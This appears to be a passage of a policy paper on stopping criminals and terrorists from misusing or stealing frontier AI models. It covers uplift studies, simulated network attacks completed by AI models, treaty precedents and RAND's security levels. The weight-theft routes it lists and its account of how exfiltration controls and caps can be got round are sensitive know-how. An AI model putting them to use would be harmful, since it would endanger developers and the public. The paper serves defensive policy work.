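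Their other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Among people with models, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without. This gap was just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 and they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

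Both groups of participants named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Watching somebody handle the equipment apparently helped more than reading an explanation. Participants with access to models thought them less useful at the end of the study than near the beginning. The models often gave wrong answers on tasks that required analysing genetic sequences.

A terrorist group could take longer than eight weeks and share the work among several people, but it would have to set up and stock its own laboratory. It would also have better models than those of mid-2025.

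Anthropic's judgement of its own later models is more worrying. In June 2026, the company released two models that share the same weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to the public, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

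In September Anthropic similarly found that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

The trial and Anthropic's statements are compatible, because they concern different models and partly different people. Hong and colleagues tested beginners with the models of 2025, while the statement about Mythos 5 concerns organisations that already have money and staff. If both are right, the most dangerous user is a group with some trained people and a laboratory, and a lone novice is less of a concern. Outsiders can check the trial's counts, but Anthropic's statement is its opinion of its own product, based on tests that it designed or commissioned. I would still not dismiss it, since a company has little to gain from telling customers and regulators that its model could help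 someone build a weapon.

### Simulated network attacks

Tests of hacking usually have no human comparison group, but they can cover an attack from beginning to end. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, and the next-best model averaged 16.

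AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

These networks are easier targets than most real ones. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. A later outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that OpenAI's model averaged a perfect score on simulated network attacks and could endanger real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

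How much this helps depends on the user's skill. An expert who could carry out all 32 steps alone saves perhaps 20 hours. Someone who could not complete the first few steps gains much more, provided they can get into the network and direct the model.

### What providers cannot see

Open-weight models can do some of this work too. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got about as far through the 32-step attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. A long run with GLM-5.2 cost roughly $46, compared with $85 for the Claude model, so a criminal could easily afford one. Safeguards barely hindered the testers.

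Anthropic nevertheless describes few confirmed cases of criminals running models on their own machines. Most of its examples of people doing so are state-linked or unclear, such as the Malian surveillance system, the Russian drone project and a Chinese military researcher's targeting software. Anthropic learned of all three because the same people were also using Claude. It would probably have seen nothing if they had used only a downloaded model.

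Providers' reports have a serious detection bias toward misuse of hosted models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds misuse through its own detection tools and enforcement staff, along with intelligence partners and public sources. Suppose 100 criminals use a hosted model, another 100 use a downloaded one, and the provider catches 30 of the first group. Its report will contain 30 cases involving the hosted model and none involving the downloaded one, even though the two kinds of misuse are equally common. Providers' reports can establish that criminals often use hosted models, but not that they prefer them to downloaded ones.

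The thefts of API keys are some independent evidence that criminals prefer closed models, since nobody needs to steal access to a model that is free to download. But a stolen key also gives the thief computing that somebody else pays for and hides the thief's identity. The extortionist who sought an unreleased Claude model is clearer evidence that at least some criminals want the best model available.

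Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models. Restricted access and stronger safeguards probably explain part of this. However, Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and the report leaves out any misuse the company failed to detect.

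## International duties aimed at non-state actors

A treaty binds only states, so a treaty on model weights could restrain the extortionist who attacked about thirty AI companies only through national law. Governments have already agreed to pass similar laws on nuclear material, biological agents and money.

### When a thief succeeds

Suppose two states conclude a treaty on frontier weights, and a gang then steals a model from a laboratory in one of them. Whether that state has broken the treaty depends on the kind of duty it accepted. Under a duty of result, it promised that no frontier weights would pass from its territory to a non-state actor, so the theft is a breach however good the laboratory's security was. Under a duty of conduct, it promised due care, which means requiring reasonable protection, inspecting the laboratory and prosecuting thieves. The theft alone is then not a breach.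 The other state would have to show that the care fell short, for example because inspectors had known of a security weakness for a year and done nothing.

In 2007, the International Court of Justice ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide but need not succeed, and that it breaches this duty only if genocide actually occurs. A rule like the second would be nearly useless for model weights, because a government could leave its laboratories unguarded for years without breaching it until somebody stole a model. Drafters can avoid this by making the precautions themselves the duty. For example, if a treaty requires a state to inspect every laboratory once a year, the state is in breach as soon as it misses an inspection.

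Breaches of a duty of conduct are hard to prove from outside because the evidence is in a laboratory's security records, which few governments would show to a rival. But a duty of result would probably work worse. Hardly any government would promise an outcome that depends on foreign thieves, and one that did would have a strong reason to hide a theft just when other states most needed to know about it. A duty of result makes more sense for a state's own actions, because any government can promise that its agencies, and hackers who act on its instructions, will not give weights to criminals.

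### Four existing regimes

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of the network through which the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every member state without requiring its signature. Paragraph 1 imposes a duty of result on states' own behaviour by forbidding them to support non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transferring or using such weapons, and from attempting, assisting or financing any of this. Paragraph 3 requires them to account for, secure and physically protect related materials, and to police borders and exports. Effective enforcement is a question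 of conduct, and is much harder to check than whether a state has passed a law.

Resolution 1540 may already apply to some AI models. Its definition of related materials includes technology that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers that technology. If a state put frontier weights on such a list because of their use in biology, the duties in paragraph 3 would arguably apply to them. But no state has to list them, and the resolution does not cover fraud or ordinary hacking.

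The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (1980) is a closer model for a duty to guard weights. It requires states to make theft and unlawful possession crimes, and to prosecute or extradite suspects. Its protection duties originally applied mainly to civilian material in international transport, but an amendment adopted in 2005 and in force since 2016 extended them to material in domestic use and storage and to nuclear facilities. Each party must maintain a protection regime "with the aim of" preventing theft, which is the wording of a duty of conduct. The state is responsible for the regime as a whole, while the licence holder has the main responsibility for protecting the material. An AI developer that holds weights could have the licence holder's role. The convention exempts material held for military purposes, and a treaty on weights would have to settle whether to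 exempt models that armed forces use.

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) forbids parties to transfer biological weapons or agents intended for them "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes terrorists. It also forbids assistance, but only to states, groups of states and international organisations. Article IV and Resolution 1540 cover much of this gap for biological weapons, but the gap would be serious in an AI treaty. A company that sells hosted access assists the user without transferring weights, so a treaty that copied Article III word for word would not cover hosted access, the route taken by most criminals known to have misused AI.

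Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development or possession of biological weapons on its territory. The word "prevent" suggests a duty of result, which a state breaches if prevention fails. But when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, no state lodged a complaint against Japan, which had joined the convention. Governments seem to treat Article IV as a duty of conduct, which requires only adequate effort. The convention has no inspectorate to judge that effort. Michael O'Hanlon, in his reply to Chan, attributes this to the fact that biological laboratories, like computers, lack the large, distinctive footprints that make other arms control easier.

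The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that an international body can put pressure on governments without a treaty. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It recommends that governments make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Its recommendations have no legal force of their own, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Assessors from other countries grade each country on whether it has the right laws and, separately, on whether those laws work. The FATF publishes the results and puts countries with serious failings on a list for increased monitoring. It asks governments to take countermeasures against the worst cases, which have long included Iran and North Korea. Foreign banks then check customers from a listed country more closely, and business there becomes slower and more expensive.

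| Regime | Who is bound | Main duty concerning private persons | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Outlaw their acquisition of the weapons; secure related materials | States' reports to a committee |
| Nuclear protection convention, as amended | States that join | Protect civilian material; prosecute or extradite thieves | Review conferences; outside missions by invitation |
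| Biological Weapons Convention | States that join | Prohibit and prevent development and possession | No inspectorate |
| FATF | No state legally | Make banks check customers and report suspicions | Peer review and public lists |

The FATF is probably the most useful precedent for access to models, because its reviewers assess whether the rules work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a similar proposal for AI by Robert Trager and others. An international organisation would certify that states meet common standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The paper also cites a study that found treaties more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement.

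The method depends on the listed country needing something from the others. A small country needs foreign banks and might need foreign chips or models. The United States and China, whose conduct matters most for AI, need much less, and the FATF has never listed either.

### Plutonium and weights

Plutonium and a frontier model are both difficult to make and easy for a thief to carry, but nuclear inspectors rely on physical facts that have no equivalent in a computer file. This limits how far the nuclear regime can serve as a guide for a treaty on model weights.

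Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium by comparing the quantity in the records with the quantity on the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which somebody could make a bomb, and looks for losses on that scale. A custodian of model weights can also keep records of every authorised copy, but those records would still match the files after a theft, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original. Logs might show an unusual transfer, but only somebody watching for copying would notice it.

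Ports and border crossings have radiation detectors, but a weights file can leave a country over the internet within hours, without passing through customs. The closest equivalent to a border checkpoint is the edge of the custodian's own network, where the custodian can at least limit and monitor what leaves.

Recovery is also less useful for stolen weights than for nuclear material. Georgian police seized highly enriched uranium from a smuggler in 2006, which took that uranium out of criminal hands. If police seize a disk with stolen weights, they cannot show that it was the only copy. The duty to locate and recover stolen material, which is central to the amended nuclear convention, would help only if police caught the thief before he had copied the file again.

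Civilian use is also harder to separate from misuse with AI models than with uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to below 5 per cent, which needs much more enrichment before it can go into a bomb, and inspectors can watch for that step. With a general-purpose model, the same file may help one person design a vaccine and another make a poison. Strict limits on the file would also stop ordinary customers, so blocking dangerous uses depends on controlling requests and users.

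Model weights are in one respect easier to guard than civilian nuclear material, which is spread over hundreds of sites. A few companies hold the most capable closed models, so an inspectorate would have few buildings to visit as long as developers did not publish the weights.

Zheng Lefeng, who also replies to Chan, has doubts about the analogy too. Their exchange came out of an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. According to Zheng, nuclear non-proliferation rested on three pillars:

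- strict controls on critical materials and technologies;
- export controls, security conventions and national obligations that made governments regulate the institutions, companies and people under their jurisdiction;
- agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable.

Zheng does not think this experience applies directly to AI. AI has low barriers to entry, is commercial and can be used for good or bad purposes, so limits on quantity and controls on materials cannot be as effective as they were for nuclear weapons.

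These doubts are justified for published models but overstated for closed ones. Zheng writes that AI is not a centralised technology, but also that most frontier models and computing infrastructure are in two countries. Both can be true, because new capabilities start in a few laboratories and spread later. Model weights can be controlled before then.

Government responsibility for companies transfers much better to AI, since it does not depend on whether the danger comes from nuclear material or model weights. A shared norm would be easy to announce but would need to specify more than the nuclear norm does. The major powers already condemn biological terrorism, but they do not agree on whether a company does wrong by publishing a model that could help with it.

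### The least strict provider

One country could impose all these duties on its own companies without a treaty, but a criminal who fails with one provider can try another. Malicious users look for the least restrictive system in either country, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage."

Non-state actors who can choose among providers are constrained only by the safeguards of the weakest one. Suppose twenty companies host equally capable models, nineteen of them stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and the last stops 20 per cent. The average is about 91 per cent, but someone who knows which company is lax can use it and have only 20 per cent of their requests stopped. If the government overseeing the other nineteen made them stop 99 per cent, that person could still use the lax company.

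National law also does little to stop a banned user from moving to a provider in another country. Anthropic's ban on the weapons cell in Yemen covered only Anthropic accounts, so it would not have stopped the cell from applying to a Chinese provider the next day. Chan suggests that the two governments share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts, patterns of behaviour and possible identities. This would help with repeat offenders, but not with people whom no provider had yet noticed. Each government would also have to trust the other not to report dissidents or commercial rivals as misusers.

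A common reply to the arbitrage problem is that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough. Chan points out that American and Chinese laboratories develop and operate the vast majority of the top models, and that the two countries also host the most powerful computing clusters. The reply is stronger than it first seems, because an agreement has to include only providers whose models are capable enough to matter. If all of those providers are in the United States and China, common safety guidelines between the two could solve the problem.

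But covering "the vast majority" is not enough, because a malicious user needs only one exception. South Korea, for example, already has developers of large models. The number of relevant providers also grows over time, as a fixed level of capability becomes cheaper to reach. Open-weight models make the problem worse immediately, because a cloud company in a third country, outside the authority of both Washington and Beijing, can download a capable Chinese model and sell hosted access to anybody. Zheng therefore considers cooperation between the two governments necessary but far from sufficient, and wants it to lead to a wider multilateral framework.

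That wider framework would include many governments with few inspectors and little AI expertise. Resolution 1540 has the same problem, and its paragraph 7 invites states to help others if they have the means. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the exchange, wants US-Chinese cooperation to include such help. Qi also warns that rules that focus narrowly on restriction could widen the technology gap between rich and poor countries. A government that expects to lose access to useful models also has little reason to join, and lax providers could then set up in its territory.

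### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but Zheng says it produced no substantive outcome. Two years later, the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent announced in Beijing seemed to give them a concrete task. The official American record, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths but does not mention the protocol or AI. China announced a dialogue but gave no date for it, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

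Members of Congress disagreed about whether to hold talks with China, and the split did not follow party lines. In a Semafor survey, the Republican James Lankford favoured a dialogue that would set some parameters, while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and feared that talks would involve theft of intellectual property. His worry is especially relevant to a duty to secure weights, because an inspector who learns how a laboratory protects its models also learns how to steal them.

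The September summit in Washington produced more. The White House announced a regular dialogue on AI, which it calls "super intelligence", and a channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's statement confirmed the channel. In their announcements, neither side committed to securing model weights or checking customers. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

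Such a channel could still be useful against non-state actors. Chan gives the example of a group that attacks one of the two countries and makes the attack appear to come from the other. A quick call might prevent retaliation against the wrong country, though it would not have kept the model away from the attackers.

Bessent set out the aims of the dialogue on 10 November, before the leaders' third meeting. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government could use such tests to identify which models need guarding, but it would still have to guard them.

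When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi reached the unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which applies to armies, not to terrorists or criminals. Xi also called for more coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), which gives no details of them. At the same summit he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Trump would accept limits agreed with Xi but not an international regulator.

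In May, Bessent spoke of keeping models away from non-state actors. In November, he instead called Chinese models dangerous and described America's technological lead as the best defence against them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Frudd quotes him attributing any AI-based attack to Chinese models. That cannot be right, since Anthropic's report describes attackers using Claude against dozens of organisations. The claim also blames the country whose cooperation he had sought.

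Rules on access can easily look like part of this rivalry. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Global Times reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Beijing would probably see a duty to check who uses a model as another such restriction, unless the checks distinguished suspected terrorists from ordinary Chinese customers.

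As of early December, the United States and China had announced no joint text that would require either government to keep AI models from non-state actors. Trump and Xi were due to hold a fourth meeting within days, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

The UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, but neither can make binding rules. Zheng proposes that China and the United States use these bodies to clarify what states must do to prevent misuse. The Security Council could go further and pass a counterpart to Resolution 1540 for AI models, which would bind every member state at once. But China and the United States can each veto such a resolution, so this route also requires their consent.

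### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Researchers have drafted more demanding agreements than governments have discussed. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals published since 2023 and combined parts of them into a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its duties would begin when the computing used to train a model passed a threshold. The lowest thresholds in the proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Scholefield and colleagues leave the number to a network of national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models.

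Above the threshold, the institutes would examine the model during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, including a risk of malicious use, the state would have to ensure that the developer paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's information security and management. Cloud computing companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing those customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential. Each state would be responsible for enforcing the treaty on its own territory, much as under the nuclear protection convention.

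Security audits are already routine in industries such as nuclear power. Scholefield and colleagues therefore count them among the measures governments could introduce soon, even though the science of testing models is still immature.

Two of its provisions need changing if the aim is to stop non-state actors. The security audits apply to developers, but they should also cover cloud companies that hold copies of the weights. The deepest tests may also give the safety institutes access to the weights. An institute that received its own copy would need to protect it at least as well as the developer does.

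The customer checks apply to people who rent chips, so they might catch a group that tried to train or run a large model on rented machines. A sect that subscribed to a finished model would rent no chips itself, and the cloud company's only customer would be the model's provider.

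## A duty to secure model weights

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have auditors check a developer's information security, but auditors need a standard to check it against. A duty to "secure the weights" could mean strong passwords or a windowless building with its own network. The reasonable level of security depends on which thieves whoever holds the weights is supposed to stop, and on where the copies are.

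### Where the copies are

During training, the weights are in the memory of a large cluster of chips. The developer saves snapshots at intervals so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. A snapshot from late in training is almost as good as the finished model, so a thief does not have to wait for the release.

The developer then loads the finished model onto a serving fleet, the machines that process customers' requests. Each server, or each group of servers that shares one model, needs a complete set of weights. A company that ran Kimi K3 on 500 servers, with one copy on each, would have 500 copies of about 1.4 terabytes each. A cloud partner may run more copies in its own data centres. Researchers also need some access to study and fine-tune the model, and at a careless company they may have copies on their own workstations.

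*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, service to the public, and installation at another organisation that runs the model independently. Weak security in any one of them can be enough for a theft because, as the report points out, a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy even when the main copy is very well protected. A treaty duty that covered only the developer's servers would therefore leave some of the easiest targets unprotected.

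*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which can be kept in a few places, with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A duty to secure weights leaves this know-how unprotected. That gap is serious if the thief is a rival developer, but much less so if the thief is a gang that could not afford a frontier training run even with perfect instructions.

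### How RAND built its scale

RAND's 2024 report compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code;
- compromising existing credentials;
- undermining the access control system;
- bypassing the main security system;
- attacks specific to AI;
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping;
- physical access;
- attacks through suppliers;
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion.

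The report also defined five classes of attacker by their resources and abilities, each able to do everything the class below it can. The researchers scored every method for every class from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility), with the help of more than 30 experts. The score estimates whether a single operation could succeed against an average technology company with ordinary security.

The five security levels follow from the five classes. A protective measure belongs to the lowest level whose attackers can feasibly use the method it blocks. If criminals can bribe an employee, for example, protection against bribery has to begin at the level meant to stop criminals. Further discussion with the experts led to adjustments, partly to build in redundancy.

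| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, insiders, industrial spies | Approval by several people, interfaces that hinder copying | Two |
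| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, encryption in use | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete isolation of stored weights | Eight |

SL3 is the right level for the non-state threat because its definition includes terrorists, criminals and disgruntled employees. SL2 is too low because its threat model leaves out insiders, whom the 2024 report calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

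RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, turns this level into 262 controls that an auditor could use. RAND adapted them from a catalogue kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to counter organised cybercrime and insider threats, and designed them to be introduced in stages over six to 12 months. The controls address 31 attack methods that such attackers could feasibly use. The earlier report judged eight of its 38 methods infeasible for anyone below a capable state, leaving a similar number, 30.

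SL5 also has a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which dates from March and appeared as a paper in May. It is meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because its sponsors want frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

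The network in this draft has no outside connections. That suits a developer whose most valuable model does research inside the company, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, but not a company that sells hosted access. In 2024, RAND's researchers did not think anyone could use existing products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A treaty that required SL5 for every frontier model would therefore, in practice, forbid most companies from selling access to one.

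### The main controls

Many of the 262 controls are ordinary good practice, such as updating software promptly. A few matter more for weights because they make a large file hard to copy.

The first measure is to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people access them. Under SL3, custodians manage storage centrally, keep the weights on dedicated machines and give staff access only through software interfaces that hinder copying. A researcher can then run an experiment on the model without being able to download it. Some experts RAND consulted thought the weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people were authorised to access them, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Good interfaces reduce this disagreement because most people who use the weights never need to read the file.

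Encryption protects a stored file or a file in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing, also called encryption in use, limits this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware, which the machine's other software and its administrators cannot read. This would be especially useful at a cloud company, whose staff could then operate the machines without seeing the weights. The technology is not finished. Thiergart and colleagues note that the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the computer's main processor, and that manufacturers do not design for physical attacks on the chip. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to get data out.

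Two-person approval means that nobody can move or export weights alone. A developer can enforce it by splitting a cryptographic key between two employees, so that neither half works without the other. This stops a lone thief and helps when an employee has been deceived. RAND's report warns that a recruiter need not reveal whom he works for, and can tell an employee who believes in openness that copying the file would serve that cause. The second employee, who has not heard this story, may ask why the first wants to export the file. The control fails if the two conspire, or if the second approves every request without reading it.

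The last control limits how fast data can leave. A device at the edge of the protected area caps outgoing traffic in hardware, so that an intruder cannot raise the limit by taking over the software. A file of 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, takes

10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours,

to leave at 10 megabytes a second. At 100 kilobytes a second it takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. The thief must stay undetected all that time and would compete with legitimate traffic for the same line.

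The idea can work because text is tiny by comparison. A token takes up about four bytes, so a user who receives 50 tokens a second needs only about 200 bytes a second.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Users served at once, text only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 50,000 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 5,000 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 500 |

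The user numbers in the last column are too low for a popular service, which has far more than 500 users at once. Images and video also need much more data than text. Spreading the users over several sites doesn't help if the same intruder gets into all of them. Ten sites, each capped at 100 kilobytes a second, could serve 5,000 users, but a thief who took a tenth of the file from each would finish in 12 days. Rounding the weights to half their precision before sending them would halve that time but lower the model's quality somewhat.

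The experts in the 2024 report disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, others ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, both could be right about different machines. A tight cap is practical for a research cluster or a model in internal use, where few results have to leave. On a large public service, the cap has to be loose, and it helps mainly by slowing a theft enough to give an alarm a day or so to go off. A cap doesn't stop somebody from carrying out a disk, so guards and device searches have to cover that.

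Limits of this kind are already partly in use. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced two-party authorisation for access to weights and preliminary controls on outgoing bandwidth. The 2024 scale introduces confidential computing and hardware limits on output only at SL4, so a treaty that simply cited the 2024 version of SL3 would require neither.

### Whether SL3 is enough

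SL3 is defined as the level that should stop non-state actors from stealing weights directly from a custodian. It may still not suffice against them, because they might get the weights some other way.

Non-state actors could get model weights through a state. An intelligence service that SL3 was not meant to stop could steal the weights and then lose them, sell them or give them to an armed group it supports. Something similar has happened with hacking tools. The US National Security Agency lost control of an exploit, which outsiders published in April 2017. The next month, the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry, but criminals also used the published exploit.

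A state that steals a model has a reason to guard it, because the weights are less valuable once everybody has them. Its security may also be better than a young company's. Non-state actors would get the weights this way only if the state stole them and then either failed to protect them or chose to share them, which is less likely than the theft alone. But the risk still matters for a model that could help kill many people. The custodian that lost the weights cannot influence whether the state lets them spread, but a treaty can have some influence by forbidding governments to steal weights or pass them on.

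The other problem is that attackers improve. RAND's scores describe what each class of attacker could do in 2024. According to Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have since warned that AI is increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a year of cases at Anthropic and found patterns that challenge the practice of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or the number of techniques they use, which is close to how RAND classifies them.

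The gap between criminals and states also depends partly on software flaws that defenders do not yet know about. RAND justifies the four layers of SL4 by the large number of such flaws that states hold. If a gang can use a model to find them, it begins to resemble the attackers SL4 is designed to stop. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair the flaws first, so the net effect is uncertain, though it probably favours careful custodians and hurts those who are slow to make repairs.

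Stopping crime syndicates and terrorists remains the right goal for SL3 as the syndicates improve, but the controls needed to achieve it will change. A treaty that fixed the 262 controls of August 2026 in its text would become weaker every year.

Even a sound SL3 system stops only most attempts. RAND's definition uses the word "likely" and gives no percentage. Suppose the system defeats 95 per cent of serious attempts and thirty groups each try once. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds with a probability of

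1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79 per cent.

Assuming that attempts are independent makes this too pessimistic, since a custodian can learn from the first attempts. But the effects of one success may be permanent, and a single criminal can make many attempts, as the Russian-speaking extortionist did.

Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. SL3 is a reasonable minimum for models that offer substantial uplift. The case for adding SL4's output limits and encryption is strong for the few models that could help cause mass deaths, because a single theft could do so much damage. Those measures also help against criminals who have begun to work like states.

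### What developers have promised

Companies have their own reasons to guard weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But Nevo, the lead researcher of RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem. A developer whose weights are stolen suffers the commercial loss, but the victims of any attack that uses them suffer most of the other harm, so the developer will tend to spend less on security than the public would want.

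Companies' promises vary and are less strict than they appear. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised protection against most criminals and terrorists for models at its third safety level. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, and around ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. Those are presumably the most important non-state groups for a treaty to address. The Frontier Safety Framework that Google DeepMind published in 2025 uses RAND's scale directly, but recommends only SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or chemical weapons, and reserves SL3 and above for models that speed up AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes types of control, such as layered defences and access management, without naming a RAND level.

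The companies wrote all three policies themselves and can revise them. The SL5 draft lists senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors but says that this does not imply endorsement, and it contains no promise from either company to reach SL5.

On 30 April 2026, Senators Grassley and Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They asked how the companies manage insider threats, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies to notify the government (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

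Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, sent similar letters on 30 September to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights, and details of their defences. He wrote that theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead with one click, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French translation of a Reuters story. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

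Khanna's distinction is useful for a treaty because the danger he attributes to non-state actors threatens China as much as the United States, whereas the loss of a national lead gives Beijing no reason to help. But the letters also show that a senior member of the relevant committee has to ask whether anyone has tried to steal the weights, so no foreign government can assume it would hear of a theft.

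### What existing laws say

The European Union, California and New York have all written the security of AI models into law, in noticeably different words. (The New York entry gives the text that the legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments.)

| Text | Required protection | What it covers | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | An "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | The model and its physical infrastructure | None |
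| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Measures that meet a stated security goal | Model weights, until published or securely deleted | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers |
| California, SB 53 | "Cybersecurity practices", described in a published framework | "Unreleased model weights" | "Internal or external parties" |
| New York, RAISE Act | "Reasonable" protections | Frontier models "within the large developer's control" | "Sophisticated actors" |

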